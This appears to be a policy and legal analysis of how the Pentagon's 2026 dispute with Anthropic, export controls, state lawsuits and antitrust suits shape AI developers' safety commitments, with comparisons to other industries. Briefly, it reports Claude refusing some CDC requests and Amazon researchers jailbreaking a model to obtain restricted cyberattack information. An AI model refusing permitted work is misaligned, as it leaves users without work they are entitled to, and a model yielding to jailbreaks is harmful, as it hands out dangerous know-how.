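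The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in the uses Anthropic wanted to forbid, which were mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. The two sides disagreed about who should decide which uses to allow. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but an officer would understandably object to telephoning a supplier in the middle of an attack. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage restrictions.

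Dependence on a vendor is a more general worry, and probably the government's best argument. A military that builds its planning around one company's model also relies on that company's decisions about what the model should refuse. This matters even if the vendor is honest, because the vendor trains every new version, nobody can fully inspect the result, and replacing the model takes time. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, and one supported the government, filed by Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank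 close to the administration.

However, the argument applies to every supplier of advanced AI. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and it stopped claiming that Anthropic could access a deployed model and switch it off. It still feared that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, and it suspected Anthropic in particular because it no longer trusted the company.

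Dependence is also a reason to stop buying from a vendor, which the Pentagon was always free to do. The Pentagon argued that its ordinary powers would not cover Claude inside a subcontractor's product. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum did not mention this problem, and that existing procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. The problem also could not justify banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, and the government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose such a ban.

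### Judge Lin's ruling: punishment for publicity

To prove First Amendment retaliation in Lin's court, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response was severe enough to "chill a person of ordinary firmness", and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. If it showed all three, the government could still win by proving that it would have, and not just could have, done the same without the speech.

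The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if a company had refused the term without speaking publicly, but Lin did not believe this. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern. The private emails were respectful, and the record shows no one questioning Anthropic's trustworthiness until the dispute reached the press. Michael then cited the company's public statements in his memorandum as a reason to distrust it. Hegseth and Trump also announced the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun, which Lin thought made little sense except as a way to make a public example of Anthropic.

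Lin described how Michael and Amodei were negotiating and seemed to expect a deal, while Hegseth threatened the company and then punished it in public. The record plausibly supported the idea that officials "would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic" after punishing it, which Lin took as further evidence of retaliation. Officials would not have been willing to make a deal if the limits themselves had been intolerable.

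Lin also considered the chilling effect, in which people or companies hold back lawful speech or conduct because they fear a penalty. "A public example, by definition, operates by deterring third-party behavior," she wrote, and she presumed that the audience was other AI companies and defence contractors. She cited briefs supporting Anthropic in which trade associations and AI company employees described their fears, mostly by predicting what would happen. The legal test is based on how a hypothetical person would react, so Lin did not have to find that any developer had withdrawn or softened a promise, and her ruling is not evidence that one did.

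Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin's criticism of the government also had support on the right. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, objected to officials' flimsy security allegations and their social media attacks on businesses.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling: a penalty for the limit

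The other case depended on the 2018 law, which is worded differently. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, whereas the 2018 law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued that Congress still had hostile states and other bad actors in mind.

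Katsas, joined by Rao, disagreed. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, explains that they relied on ordinary definitions. "Manipulate" can mean to control skilfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to grant, so neither requires deceit or ill will. The majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Under that reading, a supplier can be a supply chain risk for openly refusing to allow certain uses, as well as for secret sabotage.

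As evidence of the risk, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) cites restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also cites a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Lin had given such incidents much less weight. In one, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about an operation, but the company took no action and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

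The majority's short analysis of the First Amendment claim, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length, rests on the order of events. Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but he could not find a causal link between the two. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it the 2025 contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the company gave its final refusal. Katsas did not defend Hegseth's insults, but he read the post as mainly about access to Claude for every lawful purpose and wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual."

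Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had already called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing, as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*. She rejected the majority's broad definition of risk and thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by "nefarious actors" using deception. (The Clearinghouse's summary wrongly describes her as arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition.) She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable is immediately a supply chain risk. She did not reach the question of retaliation because she would have decided the case on the statute.

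| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and the section 3252 designation | Exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Open contract limits as a supply chain risk | No, the law targets covert acts | Yes, whatever the supplier's motive |
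| Burden of proof on retaliation | Shifts to the government once speech is a substantial motive | Anthropic must prove that speech caused the penalty |
| Reason for the penalty | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Outcome | Unlawful | Upheld |

Together the rulings keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain but remove the bans on its use by other agencies and on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending on 16 November, when the Clearinghouse last updated its docket. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower threat. If the full court agreed, it could strike down the designation on that ground alone, and developers still wouldn't know whether the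 court regards the episode as retaliation.

### Which explanation fits the events

The timing is weaker evidence than either court suggests. The penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal, as Lin emphasised, but that was also the day of the deadline. Hegseth had set the deadline before Amodei's statement, and it required Anthropic to sign, not to stop talking. If Amodei had said nothing and let the deadline pass, the threat would still have applied. In an April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), all three appeal judges, including Henderson, had described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

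Publicity may still have provoked the ultimatum. By 24 February the Pentagon had seen the essay, the interview and weeks of press coverage. The government also weakened its account in San Francisco by arguing that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever the contract said. Lin pointed out that, if so, signing on 27 February would not have saved the company. Yet Hegseth had offered to spare it if it signed.

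The breadth of the penalties is better evidence for Lin's view. A dispute over a contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, and perhaps why it would want Claude out of its contractors' products, but not why a mortgage regulator had to stop using it or why a defence contractor could not buy it for unrelated work. The D.C. Circuit did not have to account for those wider measures because it was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The two rulings therefore conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic may have lost its place in that supply chain because of the limits, and may have faced the much wider ban because it had defended them in public.

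How much the publicity mattered depends partly on what was in the draft that Michael called "very close". If the draft kept some version of the two limits, then the Pentagon could accept them in private, and Lin's account is probably right. If Anthropic had given them up, the email shows only that the pressure was working. Lin describes the attachment in her order only as updated contract language, so her suggestion of a quiet deal remains plausible but unproven. The best comparison would be a company that had privately insisted on the same limits, but according to Hegseth, no other vendor had raised the issue.

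Neither court concluded that the government was mainly punishing a political opponent, although Trump's language suggests it was. Amodei thought so too, telling staff in an internal memo that leaked in early March that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had held to its red lines. If he was right, other developers could protect themselves by courting the administration, whatever their safety policies. But the same administration had signed the $200 million agreement in July 2025, when Anthropic's support for regulation was well known. Political hostility may have made the punishment harsher, but it probably did not start the dispute.

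### What another developer would conclude

In the earlier numerical example, a committed developer facing a 50% chance of punishment did best to promise in private, where it still gained 1. That assumed officials punish publicity, so a private promise carried only a tenth of the risk of a public one. If officials instead punish the limit itself, a private promise is never the best choice, because it carries the same risk as a public one and earns less trust. The developer does best to promise publicly when the threat is mild and to drop the limit when it is severe. At the example's 50% chance of punishment, a private promise now loses the developer 8 on average, and dropping the limit is best.

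A developer also has to act without knowing which explanation is right. Dropping the limit protects the developer under either explanation, but hiding the limit helps only if officials object solely to the publicity. With these numbers, the developer would have to be about 89% sure of that before hiding the limit became better than dropping it. The two conflicting rulings make that confidence hard to justify, so a developer with a lot of government business has more reason to drop a limit than to hide it.

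The reasoning applies most directly to usage restrictions, because a government customer always knows what terms it has been asked to sign. But officials may never learn of a developer's limits on its own training and releases if the company keeps them internal, so secrecy could protect the company even from officials who would object to the limits themselves.

Safeguards inside the model are somewhere in between. The D.C. Circuit treated the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the risk, drawing on the company's own descriptions of that training, including Amodei's. A developer might respond by training fewer refusals into the models it supplies to the military, which could be reasonable for a customer with lawful but unusual needs. It might also publish less about how its models decide what to refuse, and the public would then know less about the commercial versions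 too.

General advocacy is the safest course for a developer under both rulings. Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects it, and according to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years without the Pentagon acting against it. A lawyer could tell a developer that it may publish essays on the dangers of autonomous weapons and ask Congress to restrict them, as long as it signs the any-lawful-use term. The company would then keep talking about safety but give up the limit that had made its talk informative by requiring a sacrifice.

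Even that advice carries some risk. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin concluded that it would, but a developer can rely on her ruling only after being punished and going to court.

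## Other political and legal costs of speaking about safety

The Pentagon had power over Anthropic because it was one of the company's customers. Other officials, and people outside the federal government, can create political or legal problems for a developer that speaks about safety, even if it has never sold anything to a military. Few of these pressures count as retaliation, and several push developers to promise more.

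### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that requires the large language models federal agencies buy to be truthful on questions of fact and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

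The order concerns what models produce, not what companies say about danger. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. A promise to test for biological weapons risk is well outside the order's scope, but a promise about bias might fall within it. At the White House in 2023, several AI companies promised to study harms such as bias. A hostile official could now read a detailed plan for reducing bias as proof that the developer had built an ideology into its model. A cautious developer might therefore describe that work in blander terms.

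However, vendors can satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as their evaluations or the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). This rewards openness, although the order does not require vendors to make these documents public.

This order gives only one example of an ideological dogma, which leaves officials room to retaliate against a company they dislike. But it applies to every vendor and allows exceptions for national security systems. Trump called Anthropic "woke" in February 2026, but the Pentagon based its designation of the company on two supply chain laws.

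### Accusations of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI and crypto czar, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of attempting this by spreading fear about AI. In June 2026, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (The National, 2026).

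This accusation is a direct response to speech about safety. Anyone can make it, and the company doesn't lose a contract or pay a fine as a result. Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI lead, complained in similar terms about Amodei's "fear-mongering", which is ordinary public argument. When the accusation comes from someone close to the president, it also gives other developers a hint of how officials may receive their next statement, so they may think punishment is more likely. The accusations are well documented, but they are criticism rather than retaliation unless a penalty follows.

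The accusation of regulatory capture has some merit. Testing and reporting rules burden small companies more than large ones, so a big developer can benefit from rules it sincerely thinks necessary. A promise that binds only the company making it is harder to attack as capture because it doesn't burden rivals. If accusations of capture were the only pressure, developers would say less about what the law should require but keep making promises about their own models. The courts in the Pentagon dispute clearly protected advocacy, which is also the kind of safety speech that Sacks attacks most.

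### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5, its newest public model, or Mythos 5, the underlying model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the company had earlier received a 90-minute deadline to take the models down, with no detail about the threat.

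Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Nolan describes reports that Amazon researchers had got the model to give them restricted information about cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials the day before the order. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026).

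Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the seriousness of the jailbreak. The company said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, previously known security flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before release. This is a fair reply about the demonstration, but a weaker one to an official who fears that a small hole in the safeguards means there are bigger ones, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a broad jailbreak.

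The two sides also disagree about who was being unreasonable. Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official similarly said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

Several observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that the model really alarmed officials and treats the order as another attempt to use the law against a company the administration disliked. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had neither published the order nor explained why it applied to one developer, which invited speculation. Sacks denied any link with the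 Pentagon dispute, but he had made his remark about regulatory capture only a few hours earlier. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether this was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

Ball's uncertainty seems right. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin had a memorandum that complained about Anthropic's behaviour in the press. The legal grounds that Mayer Brown lists for the June order concern emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, not the company's opinions. An official also told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other model on the market was as capable. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.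 So the June order is alleged to be retaliation, and the motive is plausible, but nobody has documented it.

The order's legal basis was unusual. The export control bureau had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and companies relied on this. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world, although it thought the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. An overreaching order makes the next one hard for any developer to foresee, even though it doesn't prove a bad motive.

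The controls ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the terms (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July in what Bove (2026) called a fragile truce (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards for present and future releases. It also trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases.

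The controls therefore produced additional safety commitments, made to the government under pressure. They may also have discouraged candour. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. Anthropic had announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, and the White House soon began the talks that led to its June executive order on AI. A developer that saw this might describe its next model's abilities less vividly. But it could not rely on silence to hide them, because other companies and the government also test models.

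### An early-access framework that nobody outside can read

That executive order, signed ten days before Lutnick's letter, set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), agencies use a classified process to measure hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered". Developers can then give officials access up to 30 days before public release, and give some operators of critical infrastructure early access. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute to support it.

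But a developer would be unwise to treat the process as optional. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow it. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The quotation appears in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion about licensing.

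The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers had read it by September, while most open-source developers had not had a preview. Sacks's complaint about big companies benefiting from regulation would apply here. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and received 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement in the lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

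The public may be losing another source of information. In June, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

The framework could allow political retaliation. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, but it offers this as a hypothetical. The framework's secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect, and would also make it hard for an honest official to disprove a false accusation of it.

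Even without favouritism, the framework changes who receives a developer's promises. A company can make detailed commitments to officials about testing and timing, and tell everyone else only that it follows the federal process. Nobody can check that statement without the text. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

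### When a safety claim becomes evidence

State attorneys general can sue companies that mislead consumers, and some have begun to do so over claims about AI safety. On 1 June 2026, the Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI and Altman. The first numbered paragraph of the complaint reads "Not so" and cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls in a footnote. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and offered instructions to children considering suicide, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reported that the ten counts include deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each misled user as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for 100,000 users would be $1 billion.

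Eight more states sued OpenAI in October with similar allegations (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", a public safety claim that another state could challenge in court.

These suits don't look like retaliation for speaking up about safety. The states think OpenAI's assurances are false, and they are asking for more protection. An ambitious attorney general may also see a political benefit in suing a famous company. But a developer can defend itself against these suits by showing that what it said was true, which was no help to Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

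Florida is attacking claims that a product is safe. A safety framework consists mostly of promises about what the company will do, and the same kind of law can apply to a broken promise if consumers relied on it or the company never meant to keep it. California goes further by fining large developers that depart from their own published frameworks. A watchdog has already accused OpenAI of violating that law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The accusation came in February, weeks before the Pentagon punished Anthropic, so developers already had a legal reason to reconsider their wording when that happened.

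In principle, liability for broken promises makes public promises more believable. In the earlier numerical example, an uncommitted developer expected to lose only 1 from getting caught, so it kept making insincere promises after the committed developer had stopped making promises. If lawsuits raise that expected loss to 4, the uncommitted developer stops when the chance of political punishment reaches 30%, before the committed developer stops at 35%. But a careful company can also break a detailed promise by accident. If that risk adds an average loss of 2 for the committed developer, it stops at 25%, again before the uncommitted one. Liability therefore helps only if courts treat bad faith much more harshly than honest mistakes.

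Developers can easily reduce this risk by using vague wording. A prosecutor can check "we will test every model for 30 days" against the company's records, but would struggle to prove that a company did not "take safety seriously". A developer could therefore continue running all its tests but have its lawyers delete the sentence that describes them.

### The antitrust suit

Developers that make safety commitments together also risk antitrust lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American antitrust law lets successful private plaintiffs collect three times their losses, and even an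 unsuccessful case can force companies to hand over internal emails.

The subscribers would have to prove that there was an agreement. Four executives who separately say that AI is moving too fast have not necessarily agreed to anything. A company's promise to slow down if the others do makes the most commercial sense, but it increases the legal risk because it sounds like an offer.

The suit isn't political retaliation, because the government didn't bring it, but the government could reduce the antitrust risk. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until regulators issue guidance, lawyers have good reason to tell executives not to discuss a joint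 pause in public, and even more reason to stop them from negotiating one in private. The antitrust risk also makes it harder for developers to protect themselves from political retaliation by making safety commitments jointly.

### Penalties for having too few safeguards

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A developer can't avoid that kind of claim by promising less. If OpenAI had published nothing about safety, California could still argue that the company should have protected the public better, and a record of careful testing would help OpenAI's defence.

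California had already obtained commitments from OpenAI through a binding agreement, which its attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed before approving the company's restructuring in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. OpenAI cannot drop that requirement by changing its published policies. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that fifteen states have separately demanded more transparency from the company about the break-in.

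Some evidence suggests that legal pressure changes what companies do. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the steps OpenAI had taken. Bloomberg's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some chatbot companies had begun changing their policies and practices to prepare for investigations. A company could prepare by adding safeguards or toning down its claims about them, and would probably do both.

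### Which pressures silence developers

Developers are most likely to stay silent when speaking is the only source of the risk. The antitrust suit should discourage them from discussing a joint slowdown, and accusations of regulatory capture should discourage them from calling for new laws, but neither gives a company much reason to weaken the limits it sets for itself. The export controls might make developers quieter about their models' dangerous abilities, but this is less certain because officials may react more harshly if they learn of a danger from someone else.

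Deception suits and California's fines are more likely to make developers vague about safety than silent, because a large developer can hardly say nothing about it. The "woke AI" order could also make promises about bias vaguer. The early-access framework would instead make promises more private, and perhaps more detailed, since officials can insist on specifics that a public document leaves out.

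California's November suit is the clearest pressure towards stronger commitments, at least in practice. Whether the company also strengthens its written commitments depends on whether its lawyers are more afraid of a claim that it did too little or a claim that it did less than it said. The June settlement with Commerce also strengthened Anthropic's commitments, but the government could ask for something quite different next time.

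Legal and political pressure would probably soften different parts of what a developer publishes. Fear of deception suits is likely to soften claims about how safe a product is, especially at OpenAI, which has faced most of these suits. Developers that fear political punishment, including those no state has sued, would probably soften passages about government use and criticism of officials.

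## What companies in other industries did under political threat

A company that fears retaliation from officials can say less about its practices, change them, or do neither. Outsiders can easily confuse the first two, since a company that deletes a promise from its website may still be keeping it. AI developers have had less than a year to react to the punishment of Anthropic. Banks, law firms, and companies with climate or diversity programmes came under pressure earlier, so researchers and reporters have had more time to measure how they responded.

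### Companies that worry about politics lobby more

*Firm-Level Political Risk* (Hassan, Hollander and colleagues, 2019) measured individual US companies' exposure to politics by the share of their quarterly earnings calls with investors and analysts that dealt with political risks. Software identified those parts of the calls by looking for political phrases close to words like "risk" and "uncertainty". Companies with higher scores had more volatile share prices, cut back on hiring and investment, and lobbied and donated more. A company that spent more time discussing the risks of one political topic tended to lobby more on that topic in the next quarter, but not on others.

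The study's measure of political risk covers everything from budgets to health regulation, so little of it is punishment for a public stance. It would also miss a company too frightened to mention a hostile official to its investors. The study suggests that worried companies talk to the government more, but it did not look at public promises.

### Banks that gave up business in Texas

In 2021 Texas barred its cities and towns from contracting with banks that limit their business with the oil, gas or gun industries. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) studied the effect on municipal bonds, which cities sell to pay for projects such as schools and water systems. Five of the largest underwriters (banks that buy new bonds and resell them to investors) left the state. According to Quartz, they had accounted for more than a quarter of competitive-bid offers. Borrowing costs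 rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points for the cities that had relied on them. The paper estimates the extra interest at $300 million to $500 million on the $31.8 billion that Texas issuers borrowed in the first eight months.

These banks seem to have kept both their policies and their public position, and lost business as a result. But the study measured what cities paid, not how the banks lent. A bank could have kept its written policy while lending more freely to oil companies. A bank that quietly dropped a policy to stay in Texas would not be counted as an exit, so we can't infer from the five exits how many banks gave in.

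Texas also made the choice unusually easy for banks to assess. The law specified which policies would exclude them and from what, so a national bank could compare that loss with its income everywhere else. AI developers have no similar list of which policies would bring retaliation and what they would lose.

### Climate targets that companies keep quiet about

Greenhushing means playing down climate efforts or keeping silent about them. In 2022 South Pole, a consultancy that develops carbon offsets, surveyed 1,200 large companies in 12 countries, all with net-zero targets. Most had set science-based targets, but 23% did not plan to publicise them, The Japan Times (2022) reported. Grist describes a later South Pole survey in which about 70% of sustainability-minded companies were hiding their goals. The difference may partly reflect different questions and samples, and both surveys relied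 on companies' own accounts of what they were doing.

The 2022 result came more than two years before Trump returned to office, so fear of his administration cannot explain it. Companies in the later survey wanted to comply with new regulations and avoid public scrutiny. Motives also vary by region. IHRB's *'Green hush' risks just transition momentum when it's needed most* (2025) attributes green hushing to political attacks in the United States, and to lawsuits and activists in Europe who accuse companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating their environmental record.

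Some evidence suggests that companies kept their climate goals. More than 4,000 companies reported climate targets to a disclosure project in 2024, according to CleanTechnica (2025), and 37% were raising their ambitions while 16% were lowering them. Those figures predate Trump's second term, and companies that report to a disclosure project are probably among the less secretive. The American Planning Association cites industry analyses in which most US companies maintained or increased their climate efforts in 2025. None of these sources measures emissions, which would be better evidence of conduct than targets, since targets only state what a company intends to do.

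Artiga Gonzalez and Calluzzo (2025), in *Sentiment and Sustainability*, found that environmental language in US corporate filings held steady while diversity language declined. The administration was hostile to both causes, so hostility alone is a poor explanation for why companies cut only the diversity language.

### Diversity language in annual reports

*Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges* (Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy) counts references to diversity in the annual reports of S&P 500 companies. The share of companies that disclosed something about diversity fell from 97% in 2024 to 55% in early 2026, and the share that used "DEI" or a similar term fell from 90% to 8%. The 2026 count covers only the 417 companies that had filed by the end of March, but the missing companies can't explain the drop. Even if all of them had mentioned diversity and used such a term, the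 shares would be only about 62% and 23%.

Companies tended to revise their diversity disclosures before removing them. In 2025, 40% of the index significantly revised these disclosures and 19% removed them. Financial companies were more cautious, with 74% revising and only 4% removing. Those figures suggested that banks were changing little more than their wording, but a year later financial companies had caught up with the rest, and just 60% of those that had filed still disclosed anything. Delikat and colleagues write that the importance of federal contracts influenced how and when companies acted in 2025, but by 2026 the cuts had spread across industries.

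Much of the early change was in vocabulary. The Conference Board's *DEI in Transition* (2025) compared the 2024 and 2025 reports of 81 of the largest companies and found that a third had dropped the word "equity" and 16% had cut a dedicated DEI subsection. A *New York Times* analysis in The Spokesman-Review's *How corporate America is backsliding on DEI* found that the number of companies using the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" had fallen by nearly 60%, but 297 of the 381 that had filed still discussed such initiatives. According to Governance Intelligence, the law firm A&O Shearman interpreted its own survey as evidence of a change of language, not a retreat. Reuters (2025) reported that A&O Shearman was itself one of four firms that agreed to abandon the DEI label in a settlement with federal officials.

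Some companies did change their conduct. Walmart and Meta, for example, scaled back diversity goals. But annual reports can't show how many programmes survived under a new name, and less information is available from other sources. According to Fox News, the number of Fortune 500 companies that submitted data to the Human Rights Campaign Foundation's index of policies on LGBTQ equality fell from 377 to 131 in a year. A company can withdraw from the index without changing those policies.

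Not all of this should be counted as fear of retaliation. Federal officials say they are enforcing discrimination law, and some companies may have dropped practices because their lawyers thought them illegal. In April 2026, IBM paid more than $17 million, without admitting liability, to settle claims that it had tied executives' bonuses to demographic targets while certifying to the government that it did not discriminate. The settlement covered conduct back to 2019. Companies have mostly cut mentions of practices that officials were investigating, such as hiring goals and diverse candidate lists, while disclosures about equal pay have stayed roughly constant. This looks more like a response to deception suits, in which a company's own statements can be used as evidence against it, than to a president's dislike. Concern about such suits may also explain why companies kept more of their environmental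 language.

### Law firms that settled and law firms that sued

The motive is much clearer in the law firms' case. In spring 2025 Trump issued a memorandum and five executive orders against six firms. He openly presented the orders as a response to work he disliked, according to *Fealty Oaths*, a study of the court records. ProPublica reported that the orders barred the firms' lawyers from federal buildings, ended the firms' government contracts, revoked security clearances, and required government contractors to disclose whether they worked with the firms. The disclosure rule also threatened the firms' business with private clients, much as Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings threatened Anthropic's.

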